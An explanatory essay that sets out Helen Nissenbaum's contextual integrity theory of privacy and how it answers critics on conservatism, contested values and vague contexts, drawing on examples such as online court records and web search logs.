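# Criticisms of Helen Nissenbaum's contextual integrity and her replies

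## What contextual integrity claims and how it judges a practice

Contextual integrity is a theory of what privacy is and when a practice violates it. Its central idea is that people mainly want their personal information to move in ways that fit the setting it came from, rather than to stay secret. A patient's test results, for example, may go to a specialist but not to the patient's employer. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher who taught at New York University and is now a professor of information science at Cornell Tech, proposed the theory in 2004. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, a hostile October 2025 article by the law professor Mihailis Diamantis, calls it a dominant academic theory of privacy and perhaps the dominant one. Diamantis searched a legal database for publications since 2019 that mention the theory, and only ten of the 151 results discussed it critically and chose another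 framework.

The theory grew out of the problem of privacy in public, which Nissenbaum (1998) discussed. Lawyers and philosophers had usually distinguished private matters, which deserve protection, from public ones, which anyone may observe and record. A shopping cart counts as public, since everyone in the aisle can look into it. Many people object when a data broker (a company that compiles and sells personal information) gathers a record of a shopper's every purchase, though by this reasoning the shopper has no grounds for complaint. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, points out that the distinction misses the difference between ten people who each see the cart on a different day and one party that records and stores it all.

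Nissenbaum first set out the theory in full in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004). She borrowed the political philosopher Michael Walzer's idea that society consists of separate spheres, each with its own principles for distributing goods, and argued that information has such principles too. She concluded that public surveillance violates these principles and is therefore unjust, even tyrannical. Nissenbaum (2007) offered contextual integrity (CI) as a framework for evaluating flows of information, not as a full definition of privacy, but by 2019 she was writing of "privacy, defined as CI". An objection that the theory fails as a definition therefore applies more to her later texts than to her earlier ones.

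### The four theses

The 2019 article presents the theory as four theses. Each builds on the one before, and Nissenbaum allows that a reader may accept only the first.

Thesis 1 is that privacy is the appropriate flow of personal information. "Flow" is a deliberately neutral word for any passage of information from one party to another, and the thesis does not favour stopping it. In the stock example from cryptography, Eve listens in while Alice and Bob talk. Nissenbaum denies that Eve always violates their privacy. She also thinks that talk of trading privacy for security or convenience mistakenly assumes that privacy means no flow at all. If privacy means appropriate flow, a flow needed for security can be appropriate, and then there is nothing to trade. Diamantis replies, in effect, that this moves the competing values into the concept of privacy, where someone still has to weigh them.

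Under Thesis 2, a flow is appropriate if it conforms to, or at least does not contravene, the informational norms of its social context. A social context is a sphere of social life, such as health care or education, made up of roles, activities, norms and purposes. It is not a place, although hospitals and schools are associated with particular contexts. An informational norm is a social rule about who may pass what information about whom to whom, and on what terms. Nissenbaum prefers "norm" to "rule" because norms can be implicit and can emerge without anyone setting them. For example, no law stops people from asking coworkers what they earn, but most people know not to. Other norms call for disclosure. Landlords expect tenants to give details of their finances, and taxpayers must report their earnings.

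In the 2019 article, Nissenbaum also writes that she had not previously stressed purposes enough, and that they "define the very essence" of a context. She concedes that they are often its most disputed part too. Nearly everyone agrees that health care aims to cure disease, but people disagree about whether prevention matters more than cure, or whether equity is one of its values. In *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) note that some possible flows fall under no norm, so whether they are appropriate may have no determinate answer.

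Thesis 3 is that a complete informational norm specifies five parameters: subject, sender, recipient, information type and transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information flows. Nissenbaum gives the example of a rule in American health privacy law, under which covered organisations may not show patients their own psychotherapy notes unless their psychiatrist has agreed beforehand. The patient is both subject and recipient, the organisation is the sender, the notes are the information type, and the psychiatrist's approval is the transmission principle. The subject's consent is one of many transmission principles, which also include confidentiality, a warrant and sale.

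On this view, a description of a practice is ambiguous if it omits any of the five parameters. Nissenbaum cites two large survey studies she ran with Kirsten Martin, in which people were sensitive to all five and could interpret an incomplete description in different ways. The parameters also help identify changes that are easy to miss. For example, a street camera removes reciprocity, a transmission principle, because people on the street can look back at others who are looking at them but not at the camera's operator. Defending the camera on the grounds that passers-by can already see everyone on the street overlooks this change.

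The theory has five parameters, but that number is not settled. Anupam Datta, who worked with Nissenbaum on formalising the theory, has urged her to add a sixth for how the recipient uses the information. Nissenbaum wrote in 2019 that she was "increasingly persuaded", because a company can get around limits on information flow by taking over the company that holds the data.

Norms can be bad, so a practice that conforms to them is not necessarily acceptable. Thesis 4 adds a second stage to the method by setting out how to judge whether a norm is ethically legitimate.

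In the first stage an analyst describes a practice by its five parameters and compares it with the entrenched norm, the one already established in the context before the practice arrived. A mismatch is a prima facie violation. If the US Census Bureau shared raw data with the immigration authorities, or a priest told a third party what a congregant had confessed, the first stage would catch it. The second stage is the moral evaluation, which starts with a presumption in favour of the entrenched norm and can overturn it. It has three layers:

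- The interests of the people affected. Patients want their records kept from employers; employers would like to hire the healthiest candidates.
- Ethical and political values, such as autonomy, fairness and freedom of speech.
- The functions, purposes and values of the context. Patients who fear leaks may lie to their doctors or stay away, which endangers other people's health as well as their own and so undermines what health care is for.

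The third layer sets the theory apart from an ordinary weighing of costs and benefits. It does not always favour the person the information is about. Nissenbaum accepts, for example, that health care's own purposes may justify giving a patient's information to public health officials against the patient's wishes, to contain a disease.

She also loosened the method in 2019. Her 2010 book, *Privacy in Context*, had the analyst compare a new practice with an established one. After presenting the theory to various audiences, she concluded that many new practices have no reasonable precursor, and she now holds that an analyst can map the flows and evaluate them morally without one. Diamantis, however, writes that an analyst assessing a new technology must begin by finding an older context that resembles the new one. The notes to Diamantis's article cite several of Nissenbaum's works but not the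 2019 article, so on this point the critique addresses a version of the theory that she had already revised.

### Court records, on paper and online

American courts have long presumed that anyone may see their records. While the records were on paper, most of them lay in "practical obscurity": open in law, but hard to search or spread. Then courts put records online, and defenders of the move argued that nothing had changed, because public is public. Nissenbaum holds that a comparison of the five parameters before and after can rebut this. She leaves the comparison itself to other work, including Conley, Datta and colleagues (2012), in *Sustaining Privacy and Open Justice in the Transition to Online Court Records*. Filled in, it looks roughly like this:

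| Parameter | Paper file in a courthouse | The same file online |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Parties, witnesses and anyone else in the file | The same people |
| Information type | Pleadings, testimony, personal details | The same content, now searchable and easy to combine with other data |
| Sender | The court, through its clerk | The court's website, and then any archive or company that copies from it |
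| Recipient | Whoever makes the trip, often someone with a stake in the case | Almost anyone, including employers and data brokers |
| Transmission principle | On request, in person, file by file | At a distance, at any hour, possibly in bulk |

The recipient and the transmission principle change most, and the sender changes as soon as others republish the file. Bailey and Burkell (2017) describe the loss of both the inconvenience of getting at paper records and the personal accountability that went with it. Anyone curious about a neighbour's divorce had to go to the courthouse and ask. The information type is nominally the same, so classifying information as public or private does not capture the change. Engelmann and Nissenbaum argue that considering only the data type has for decades let data brokers justify the dossiers they build from "so-called public records".

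The online file departs from the entrenched norm, which makes it a prima facie violation. An advocate of open access could argue that the norm may always have been that anyone may look, and that people went to the courthouse only because the files were on paper. Nissenbaum can answer this because she counts implicit norms as norms and treats people's expectations as evidence of them. One of her studies with Martin, which Diamantis quotes, found that respondents under 35 objected more to getting data from brokers or online government records than to asking the person directly. The channel therefore matters to some people, but this is evidence about expectations in the 2010s and cannot show what the norm was when every file was on paper.

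The moral evaluation starts with interests. Parties and witnesses may lose jobs or suffer embarrassment when strangers can find their court records by searching for a name, while journalists, researchers and prospective employers benefit from easy access. The evaluation then considers values. Public scrutiny of judges favors openness, while fairness to people who never chose to be in court favors restraint. *Electronic Court Record Access* (2014), a chapter critical of contextual privacy, adds that neutrality has played a deliberate and central part in American freedom-of-information policy since the civil rights era. This concern about neutrality has force because a rule that varies access by recipient requires an official or software to check who wants the record.

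The next step is to judge the practice by the purposes of courts. Bailey and Burkell say open courts exist to serve transparency and access to justice. They argue that a presumption of online access to personal information about parties and witnesses does little for either value and endangers a fundamental right, and they would restore some of the friction. Nissenbaum's argument about patients also applies here. Courts need witnesses, and a witness who expects her testimony to be easy to find online may not come forward.

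Hood and Nissenbaum (2013), in *Information Flows in Online Court Records*, side with neither camp. They write that entrenched norms serve as defaults, but that a new flow can override them if it serves the purposes of the context better. They also think courts can avoid choosing between "open" and "sealed", because tags in an electronic file can mark which parts are open, to whom and under what conditions, which was never realistic on paper. A court could, for instance, publish its reasoning to everyone but show a witness's address only to the lawyers in the case. To try this out, Hood and Nissenbaum were designing a study that would mark up selected documents from RECAP, an archive of federal court records.

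### The critics, and where Nissenbaum answers them

Doubts about contextual norms are slightly older than the theory's name. Lisa Austin warned in 2003 that a focus on such norms could blur privacy with other matters, such as harassment and defamation. Diamantis cites Austin and many of the later critics, among them:

- Michael Birnhack (2011): many steps of the method call for normative judgments, so the result depends on who applies it.
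- James Rule (2019): conscientious analysts with the same facts would not necessarily reach the same conclusion.
- Nora McDonald and Andrea Forte (2020): an analysis built on norms misses the privacy needs of vulnerable people.
- Neil Richards (2021): the theory is a manipulable "theory of creepy".
- Ibo van de Poel (2022): a technology can reinforce injustice without breaking any entrenched norm.
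- Alexandra Prégent (2025): the theory is too indeterminate for evaluating socially disruptive technology.

Diamantis himself objects that judges who applied the theory would gradually come to favour corporations over the people whose data they collect.

Nissenbaum's side of the argument spans two decades. After the 2004 article and the 2010 book, her 2011 essay *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* criticised the habit of treating the internet as mainly a commercial place. She published two papers in 2015, *Respect for Context as a Benchmark for Privacy Online* and *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*. The second starts from the privacy bill of rights that the Obama White House proposed in 2012. Her latest restatements are the 2019 article and the 2025 chapter with Severin Engelmann.

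According to Diamantis, the theory's developers have yet to engage meaningfully with their critics. A Google Scholar search Diamantis ran in September 2025 supports this. It covered papers by Nissenbaum and her repeat co-authors, a group of at least 55 authors. Six papers cited the critiques, but only one, a 2024 article on brain data by Daniel Susser and Laura Cabrera, acknowledged what the critique said, in a footnote referring readers to Birnhack for a longer discussion.

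Six is a low number, but it measures something narrower than the charge. Google Scholar has gaps, as Diamantis admits, and the search covered only the critical papers that the article cites. Prégent's paper appeared in 2025 and had had little time to attract citations. A citation count also misses discussion that doesn't lead to a citation. The PrivaCI Symposium, an annual meeting on the theory whose stated purpose includes critique, brought together more than 70 people in May 2025.

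The larger gap in a citation count is that it leaves out answers that name nobody, as several of Nissenbaum's do. Her 2010 book discussed the slow erosion of norms before most of these critics had written. In 2019 she wrote that "critical theorists may chide me" for trusting entrenched norms, and responded without naming one. Such passages can answer an objection in general terms, but not in the particular form that a later critic gave it. The 2019 article also opens by thanking colleagues for incisive comments, and it singles out Birnhack and the legal scholar Julie Cohen for urging her forward.

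## Does the theory defer too much to existing norms?

Contextual integrity judges new practices by the norms a society already has, so it can protect bad norms along with good ones. Both critics and Nissenbaum call this conservatism. The charge covers three arguments: that people get used to surveillance, that some injustices breach no norm, and that companies can change norms a little at a time.

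### Familiar surveillance, old injustices and gradual drift

In 2003, a year before Nissenbaum published the full theory, the legal scholar Lisa Austin warned in a passage quoted by Diamantis that "we could become used to the various forms of public surveillance". Her argument from habit applies to any account that bases privacy on social norms. Suppose a city puts cameras on every corner. Residents protest, and an analyst can name the norm that the cameras breach. Thirty years later, many residents have never known the streets without cameras, and the norm is that the police watch. The cameras are just as intrusive, but an analyst who consults only the norms no longer has grounds to object. Prégent (2025), in *Why you Should not use CI to Evaluate Socially Disruptive Technology*, applies this argument to contextual integrity. If entrenched norms are the benchmark, nobody can use the theory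 to explain why surveillance that a society has accepted is wrong from a privacy perspective.

The cameras at least breached a norm when they were new. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2022), in *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Contextual Integrity, and Conservatism About Moral Change*, objects that some technologies strengthen an existing imbalance of power without ever breaching an entrenched norm, so a method that looks for departures from norms misses them. Van de Poel was responding to Elizabeth O'Neill, who had extended contextual integrity from privacy to all human values. One of van de Poel's examples, a coal plant that can harm the climate without disrupting any social norm, applies only to O'Neill's extension, because Nissenbaum never offered her theory as a test for climate harm.

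The point about power does apply to privacy. A welfare office that has always required claimants to hand over their bank statements might start running them through software that stops payments at the first discrepancy. All five parameters would stay the same, so the first stage of the method would find no violation. Datta's proposed parameter for use would flag the software but not the older rule that poor people must show officials their bank statements, and that rule may be the deeper injustice.

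Diamantis argues that people notice and resist an abrupt change in how information flows, but a firm can move gradually from an acceptable practice to an unacceptable one in steps too small to provoke anyone. After each step the new practice becomes normal, and the next step departs only slightly from it. A phone app might use a user's location only while open, then in the background as well, then keep a month's history, and finally share that history with advertisers, which few users would have accepted at the start.

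Drift is less of a threat if someone checks for it diligently. Nissenbaum (2010), in *Privacy in Context*, would flag the sharing with advertisers because it adds a recipient. A firm's change can go undetected when nobody compares the new practice with existing norms, or when the change is only a matter of degree, such as keeping data for 40 days instead of 30.

In 2021, Neil Richards described contextual integrity as a "theory of creepy." Diamantis reports that Richards considers the theory manipulable, and cites Richards's account of how Facebook constantly adjusts its data practices by testing different versions on its users. Creepiness tends to wear off with exposure, and a company that can measure reactions can look for a pace of change that users will tolerate. Nissenbaum gives the label some basis, since her book traces indignation and protest over new information technology "invariably"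 to breached norms. But on her account, a practice is suspect because it breaches a norm. The feeling that a practice is creepy is only evidence of a breach, and an analyst can find a breach even when nobody has that feeling.

Hartzog and two coauthors (2024) describe the same drift in privacy law generally. Lawmakers base their thresholds on what people expect, and small intrusions lower those expectations, so "the test of what privacy law allows is whatever people will tolerate". This does little to defend Nissenbaum's theory, because American courts have long decided privacy disputes by asking whether someone had a "reasonable expectation of privacy", and her 2010 book calls that doctrine a close conceptual ally of contextual integrity.

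### Nissenbaum's answers from 2004 to 2019

Nissenbaum's main answers predate van de Poel's and Diamantis's criticisms. In her 2004 article, she presumed in favor of the status quo but allowed good reasons to override it. In a passage that van de Poel quotes, she wrote that an entrenched framework "represents a settled rationale for a certain context that we ought to protect" unless powerful reasons support change. She listed values that could supply such reasons, including autonomy, freedom, democracy and the prevention of harm. She also acknowledged that practices can shift almost imperceptibly and change people's expectations as they do.

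Trust in old norms looks reasonable in the case of voting. The 2010 book describes how established procedures keep each ballot confidential while still allowing an accurate count and protecting voters from coercion and retaliation. Attempts to improve the process with new technology showed how delicate that balance was, since redesigning the flow of information with only one of these aims in mind could easily damage the others.

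Nissenbaum also concedes in the book that contextual integrity "as it has been described thus far" is "inherently conservative", because it treats any departure from entrenched practice as a problem. In a line that Diamantis quotes, she adds that the framework appears to provide "no buffer against insidious shifts in practice" that people come to accept as normal. Diamantis treats this as an admission of a problem that still has no answer. But Nissenbaum makes both concessions a few pages before she introduces the moral evaluation, so she was probably describing only the first stage.

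The second stage helps when somebody contests a norm, but it helps less when norms drift without anyone contesting them. Nissenbaum's response to drift was mainly the hope, expressed late in the book, that robust contexts and effective norms would keep society from "throwing away privacy in tiny bits". This assumes what the critics dispute, because if firms can wear norms down, the strength of the norms cannot be what stops them. The hope is more plausible for medical confidentiality, which the medical profession and the law defend, than for phone apps, whose users have no comparable institution to protect them.

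In 2019, Nissenbaum wrote that her approach "remains conservative". She did not reject every flow that breaches a norm, because many new flows are highly beneficial and because a theory that always upheld existing norms could only describe them, not evaluate them. She starts by favouring entrenched norms because of what she means by "appropriate". An appropriate flow is an acceptable compromise, not necessarily the best possible flow, and she presumes that an entrenched norm already represents "a settled accommodation of diverse interests" and of the ends of society and the context. She anticipated the objection that the powerful may have dictated the settlement, and relied on the moral evaluation to identify cases where they had.

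The 2019 definition also answers Austin's argument in principle, since an analyst no longer has to accept a norm just because everyone else does. The 2010 book at first describes contextual integrity as preserved whenever people respect informational norms, but in the 2019 article, flows must conform to *legitimate* norms. A city that has grown used to cameras may therefore have a norm in their favour and still have lost privacy, if the norm fails the moral evaluation.

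Prégent objects that analysts reach the moral evaluation only after flagging a practice in the first stage. If that is right, the second stage cannot help with the welfare office, where they find nothing to flag. Nissenbaum's texts allow a more generous reading. In the 2010 book's nine-step method, the evaluation follows the prima facie assessment, with no instruction to stop if analysts find no violation. Since 2019 she has also allowed them to evaluate a practice without comparing it with an earlier one, so they can examine the old demand for bank statements as well as the new software. The method still gives them no particular reason to examine a practice that nobody regards as new.

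Many users of the theory never reach the second stage. Sebastian Benthall, Seda Gürses and Nissenbaum surveyed computer science papers that use contextual integrity, and Diamantis quotes their 2017 finding that none based its technical contribution on the theory's normative side. A system built without that side enforces whatever norms its designers found, so the charge of conservatism fits it well.

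### O'Neill's reply to van de Poel

O'Neill answered van de Poel in *Balancing Caution and the Need for Change* (2023). The reply defends O'Neill's own general version of contextual integrity, in which a context has integrity to the extent that its norms and practices advance the ends its participants share. O'Neill grants that some harmful technologies do not reduce integrity in this sense, but the evaluator may appeal to outside ethical principles in the last step of the procedure. A dissenter in a society that places no value on nature could still condemn the coal plant. When a technology reinforces an imbalance of power, the evaluator also considers how it affects people's individual and shared ends, even if it breaches no norm. The evaluator may conclude that the society had little integrity to begin with.

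This saves the verdicts but somewhat weakens the concept, because the verdict in the coal case then rests entirely on an independent ethical argument. Nissenbaum has less of a problem here than O'Neill, because general ethical and political values are already one layer of her moral evaluation. She can use them without going outside the theory.

O'Neill also proposes that the presumption should vary in strength, an idea Nissenbaum could usefully borrow. The older a norm is, the more reason there is to think that it serves some purpose and that society has dealt with its side effects. A norm deserves less deference if it is recent or if its circumstances have changed a great deal. Even a very old norm can be overridden. O'Neill imagines an evaluator who approves of artificial wombs because they would greatly improve the health of parents and infants, despite disrupting long-standing norms about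 pregnancy and women's role in raising children. On this approach, a privacy norm that app companies created over the past ten years would get little deference, which would weaken the argument from drift.

A norm's age is imperfect evidence of its merit, though. Van de Poel had already pointed out that norms may last because they suit the powerful, and that changing norms too slowly can be the greater danger when new kinds of moral problem arise. Giving older norms a stronger presumption in their favor would not help the welfare claimants, who object to an old rule.

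### Do the values give an answer?

Most of these answers rely on the moral evaluation to correct bad norms, which it can do only if its values favor one conclusion over another. Michael Birnhack doubted that they do in a 2011 review of Nissenbaum's book. He called the method a "seemingly neutral decision heuristic", in words that Diamantis quotes, but argued that many of its stages require normative judgments that depend on "the eyes of the beholder". The method's nine steps support his point. Identifying the senders and recipients is mostly factual, but the analyst must also choose the prevailing context, decide which norms apply to it, assess threats to autonomy, justice and equality, and judge how the practice affects the purposes of the context.

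Rule (2019), a sociologist, argues in *Contextual Integrity and its Discontents* that most social norms are volatile and highly contested, especially where practices change quickly, and that thinkers tend to adopt whichever reading of them fits the values they already hold. Prégent illustrates this with libraries. Nissenbaum takes strict confidentiality, as set out in the profession's Library Bill of Rights, to be the norm for borrowing records. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, however, the USA Patriot Act allowed the government to obtain those records from librarians, and an evaluator who put security first could have treated that as the prevailing rule. Nissenbaum can reply that the Act was new in 2001, so the presumption in favour of existing norms supported confidentiality, but this reply gets weaker the longer such a law stays in force.

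Rule calls terms such as justice, fairness and equality "textbook cases of essentially contested concepts", meaning that even competent users disagree about what they require. Contextual purposes were supposed to give firmer guidance, but Rule disputes those too. Nissenbaum lists relieving physical suffering, curing illness and promoting health as purposes of American health care. Prégent, developing Rule's point, replies that the American system runs mostly on a free-market model. One could therefore argue that its dominant values are commercial: efficient diagnosis, getting drugs to market sooner, and communication between branches such as pharmacists and doctors.

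The choice of purposes can decide a case. Suppose a pharmacy chain wants to give prescription records to a drug company, which would use them to recruit patients for trials and finish the trials faster. On Nissenbaum's list of purposes, the flow may well fail, because patients who hear of the arrangement might conceal their conditions or stop filling prescriptions. It probably passes if getting drugs to market quickly is a leading value of health care.

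Prégent's list conflicts less with Nissenbaum's than it appears to. Efficient diagnosis, earlier access to drugs and better communication all help to cure people, so they are partly means to the purposes she names. A free clinic that ran at a loss would still be providing health care, but a clinic that made money without treating anyone would not. This supports her claim that purposes like curing people define the context, but it doesn't help to rank them. Some people think that prolonging individual lives matters more than average health across the population. Some think doctors should respect whatever patients choose, and others that doctors have a duty to steer them. A pill bottle that reports missed doses to the doctor without asking the patient looks appropriate if doctors should steer patients, and intrusive if they should respect patients' choices.

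Diamantis adds that the theory does not rank values, even a context's purposes against general values such as freedom. The 2010 book offers some guidance, since its eighth step has the analyst interpret moral and political factors in light of the context's purposes. Nissenbaum defends reporting diseases to public health officials by appeal to the purposes of health care, rather than as a general trade-off between patients' interests and other people's. An analyst can therefore start from those purposes, but the step does not settle what to do when two of them conflict.

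Prégent also notes that it is unclear whether the values are those that prevail in a context or those that ought to prevail. If the analyst uses the values that now prevail in American health care, the second stage may be as conservative as the first, and commercial interests may have shaped both. The values that ought to prevail cannot be found by describing the existing system, so someone has to argue for them. Rule expects these arguments to amount to "friendly persuasion" rather than to reveal uniquely right answers.

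### The dilemma

Nissenbaum therefore faces a dilemma. If entrenched norms decide a case, any faults in those norms carry over into the theory's judgments. Deciding by values instead lets analysts reject a bad norm, but careful analysts may then reach opposite conclusions from the same facts.

Her best answer is to treat the presumption as a burden of proof. The analyst then only has to judge whether the case against the norm is strong enough, without resolving every dispute about justice or the purposes of medicine. Sometimes the considerations all support the same conclusion. A priest who reveals a confession harms the congregant, betrays a trust and discourages other people from confessing, and it is hard to find a plausible ranking of those considerations that would excuse him. Where the case is unclear, the entrenched norm stands. This makes the theory more determinate, but also most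 conservative where people disagree most about values.

Nissenbaum can add that rival theories also rest on contested values. A rule based on consent needs an account of when consent is free and informed, and a rule based on the public/private distinction needs a way to draw the line. In 2019 she said she hoped that her evaluation was "as likely as any" to reveal the tyranny of convention. Diamantis accepts that judges would face indeterminate values under any theory, but argues that indeterminacy comes in degrees and that, "as a purely mathematical matter", a test with more contested values must be less determinate.

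The mathematics is doubtful because several values can support the same answer, as they do with the priest, while one vague term can leave a case undecided. But Diamantis is right about cases like the pharmacy's, where the values conflict. Under a rule of consent, the chain would at least know to ask the patients next.

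## Are contexts clear enough for the theory to be applied?

An analyst has to decide which context a practice belongs to before applying that context's norms. This is easy for a blood test in a hospital but much harder for web search. Nissenbaum worked through the web search example in her 2010 book, and two later critics have reworked it with different results.

Search companies keep logs of what people look up. Nissenbaum compared searching the web to borrowing from a library or using its catalogue and reference books, because the web had become a leading public store of knowledge. Librarians follow a rule of strict confidentiality, which leaves people free to explore ideas, and she concluded that search companies owe their users similar confidentiality.

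### One search log, four answers

Prégent and Diamantis keep the search log and change the comparison:

| Comparison | Norm it supplies | Result for web search |
|---|---|---|
| A library under its profession's code (Nissenbaum) | Strict confidentiality | The company must not pass the logs on |
| A library under the USA Patriot Act (Prégent) | Librarians may pass records to the government | The state may obtain the logs |
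| Magazines or television news (Prégent) | Open access | The analyst finds nothing to flag |
| A library that registers its borrowers (Diamantis) | Patrons identify themselves truthfully | Google may demand identification before a search |

Some of these alternatives are better than others. Prégent arrives at the magazine comparison by noting that Nissenbaum called both libraries and the web public repositories of knowledge, a description that also fits newspapers, radio and the Yellow Pages. But a magazine's content is open to the public, while a search log is a record of the reader. Filling in the five parameters exposes this mismatch, because the information has a different subject. Prégent could repair the example by using subscriber lists, which do concern readers and which American magazine publishers have long rented to advertisers. That comparison would favour the search companies.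 An analyst could answer that a list shows only which magazine someone takes, while a log shows every question they ask, but the five parameters do not establish whether that difference matters.

Even apart from having been new in 2001, the Patriot Act is a weaker rival than it looks, because a statute can permit an information flow that people still regard as wrong. *Position* (Shvartzshnaider and Duddu, 2025), a paper about privacy research on language models, gives the example of photographing a stranger on a train, which may be legal and still violate the stranger's privacy. The Act shows what the government could demand from librarians, but not that readers or librarians had accepted such demands.

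Diamantis gives the example of a trip to the public library in Iowa City, which asked for a driving licence before issuing a card. Giving a false identity would have been a felony. If Google is like a library, Diamantis argues, it may ask for the same details, and anyone who searches anonymously may even be violating Google's privacy. The obvious reply is that a library identifies borrowers so that it can get its books back. Someone who reads an encyclopaedia in the reading room usually shows no identification. Since nobody has to return a search result, the reason for the norm does not apply to search, and neither should the norm. This reply depends on knowing the norm's purpose, which cannot be learned just by comparing the two practices.

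Diamantis also expects Google to reject the library comparison. Google would probably describe its users as consumers of its services, or as the product it offers to advertisers. The advertisers and the websites in the search results take part too, and each might describe the context differently. Diamantis thinks all of these descriptions could be accurate but impossible to reconcile. Other theories also leave room for dispute, over whether someone consented or whether a place was public, but Diamantis thinks they allow a much narrower range of plausible answers.

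### Prégent's case against borrowed norms

Prégent identifies two faults in the library example. The first, "the problem of invalid comparison", arises when an analyst judges a practice in one context by the norms of another. On Nissenbaum's own account, norms deserve respect because they have developed together with a particular context, its history and its purposes, so a library's rule has that authority in libraries. Prégent would let an analyst compare a library's paper records with digital records on a standalone computer in the same library, but would not let the analyst compare the library with the web.

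"The problem of the prevailing norm" can arise even within a single context, because the analyst has to choose which of several competing norms should prevail. A dishonest analyst can choose one that the new practice already satisfies and so avoid flagging anything at the first stage.

Prégent overstates Nissenbaum's claim about the library by quoting her as calling it a "complete comparison point". The book's full phrase, which Diamantis quotes, is "plausible if not complete comparison point". She was offering an analogy, and analogies can be legitimate across contexts when the same reason applies in both. For example, if confidentiality protects free inquiry in a library, and people now inquire through a search engine, there is a case for confidentiality in search too. But then the shared purpose justifies the conclusion, and the library mainly helps the analyst notice it.

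Prégent's larger claim is that contextual integrity cannot assess "socially disruptive technologies" when they first appear. These severely upset the norms and values of a context, and Prégent's examples include civil aviation, the contraceptive pill and the public release of the World Wide Web in 1993. The old norms no longer fit, new ones have not settled, and the technology has also changed the values that the moral evaluation would use. An analyst cannot validly borrow norms from a similar context, and so can apply the theory only in retrospect, once a stable context exists again. Prégent admits that there is no clear threshold for calling a technology disruptive, so it may be unclear whether the theory applies to a given case.

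In *Olmstead* (1928), the US Supreme Court allowed police to tap telephone lines without a warrant, and in *Katz* (1967) it reversed its position. In *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, Nissenbaum attributes the change to the way phone calls had become an integral part of social life, which fits Prégent's view that sound judgments come late. But Justice Louis Brandeis had already argued in his 1928 dissent that wiretapping invaded privacy, using values that predated the telephone. People knew why they wanted private conversations even though the norms for telephone calls were unsettled. To be wholly beyond the theory, a technology would have to overturn purposes as well as norms, and few technologies do that all at once.

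### How far Nissenbaum's answers reach

Nissenbaum had addressed part of the boundary problem before either critic wrote. In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (2011), she denied that the internet is a single context with its own privacy rules. People bank, worship, shop and look for medical advice online, and each activity remains tied to the part of social life it came from.

Her 2015 papers took up a practical version of the question. One principle of the White House's privacy bill of rights was that companies should use personal data in ways "consistent with the context in which consumers provide the data". Nissenbaum called context "a mercilessly ambiguous term" and examined four meanings that companies and others had given it in the policy debate:

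- **Technology or platform.** Whatever a system makes possible would become acceptable. When Mark Zuckerberg said that Facebook had changed privacy norms, he would have been right by definition.
- **Business model.** Each company would set its own limits according to what it found profitable, which amounts to a blank cheque.
- **Industry sector.** Common standards might improve on the policies of individual companies, but the information industry would be writing the rules for its own use of information.
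- **Social domain.** The norms and purposes of spheres such as health care, education and friendship would set the limits.

Nissenbaum defended reading "context" as social domain, and proposed inserting the word "social" before "context" in the White House's principle of respect for context. A fitness-tracking app and a taxi app may both run on phones, but on her reading their makers have different duties because the apps serve different parts of people's lives.

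Diamantis imagines Google describing its users as a product for advertisers. That describes how Google earns money, and Nissenbaum had rejected business models as a definition of context ten years earlier, so her earlier work answers much of the imagined argument. Diamantis argues that the theory still requires neutrality between companies and users, and cites *Respect for context as a benchmark for privacy online* (2015) for the principle that neither side may be the "sole arbiter" of a context. In the companion paper, Nissenbaum uses almost the same words specifically about business interests, which she thinks should count but not decide the matter alone.

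Google has a better argument. Nissenbaum includes commerce among her social domains, so the company could accept her definition and claim that search belongs there. She could reply by appealing to purposes, which she emphasized in 2019 and now treats as the essence of a context. People use a search engine to find things out, and advertising pays for the service without changing its purpose, just as advertising does not turn journalism into retail. This reply works less well when someone searches for running shoes. A search for symptoms belongs with health care, and a search for a divorce lawyer belongs with family life and law. The 2011 essay therefore implies that one search log spans many contexts. Applying a single confidentiality rule to the whole log needs a further argument, perhaps that a company cannot reliably sort the queries.

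The other 2019 revision says that a practice can be evaluated without comparing it to an earlier one, which almost completely answers the objection about invalid comparison. Prégent cites the 2019 article for Nissenbaum's concession that finding the relevant entrenched norms may be impossible, but does not discuss this revision, which appears earlier in the same article. An analyst can now evaluate a search engine without comparing it to a library. The searcher is both sender and subject, the company is the recipient, the information is a query, and the searcher provides it to get an answer. Passing the search log to employers or insurers would harm searchers, threaten their freedom of thought and discourage them from asking about illness or politics. These are good reasons to limit sharing strictly.

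They do not yield quite the same rule as the library did. Search companies also use old queries to improve results, which serves inquiry, so the analyst must decide how long the companies may keep the queries and in what form. Nissenbaum acknowledges that a clear comparison lets an analyst choose the better performer. Giving up that comparison removes the risk of choosing the wrong precedent, but makes the analysis depend more on the moral evaluation, where Rule's objection about contested values applies. The problem of the prevailing norm also remains wherever an analyst relies on existing norms.

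### Putting the theory into logic and surveys

Computer scientists showed early on that informational norms can be precise. In *Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, Barth, Datta, Mitchell and Nissenbaum (2006) translated them into temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen before or after an event. In their model, people in roles send one another messages about someone. A positive norm permits a message under certain conditions, and a negative norm forbids it unless certain conditions hold. A message is acceptable if it satisfies at least one positive norm and every negative norm that applies. The rule about psychotherapy notes becomes a negative norm that forbids a covered organisation from sending patients their own notes unless a psychiatrist has already sent the organisation an approval. A computer can check a record of messages against such a rule.

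The team expressed parts of American health, financial and children's privacy law in this way. The health and financial rules contain all five parameters, which Nissenbaum regards as evidence that lawmakers attend to them when they need precision. The formal work answers the complaint that norms are inherently vague, but only where someone has already fixed the roles and rules. For example, the logic can be used to check whether a search company has kept its logs confidential, but not to determine whether a searcher is more like a library patron or a customer.

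To find out what people expect, Martin and Nissenbaum used factorial vignette surveys, in which respondents rate short scenarios. The details vary systematically so that researchers can estimate how much each one affects the ratings. *Measuring Privacy* (2016) used sentences stating that a certain actor collects a certain type of information for a certain use. Respondents judged commercial use inappropriate even when people had willingly disclosed the information, which counts against treating a typed query as free for any use. *Privacy Interests in Public Records* (2017) found strong expectations of privacy even for facts in public records, such as whether someone had voted in the last election.

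These results support the theory's central claim that the type of information alone does not determine whether its flow is appropriate. They are weaker evidence that exactly five parameters matter. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu point out that the 2016 scenarios varied only three factors, which Martin and Nissenbaum chose to do to keep the scenarios readable. The 2016 survey alone therefore cannot establish Nissenbaum's later statement that her two studies showed that people appreciate all five parameters.

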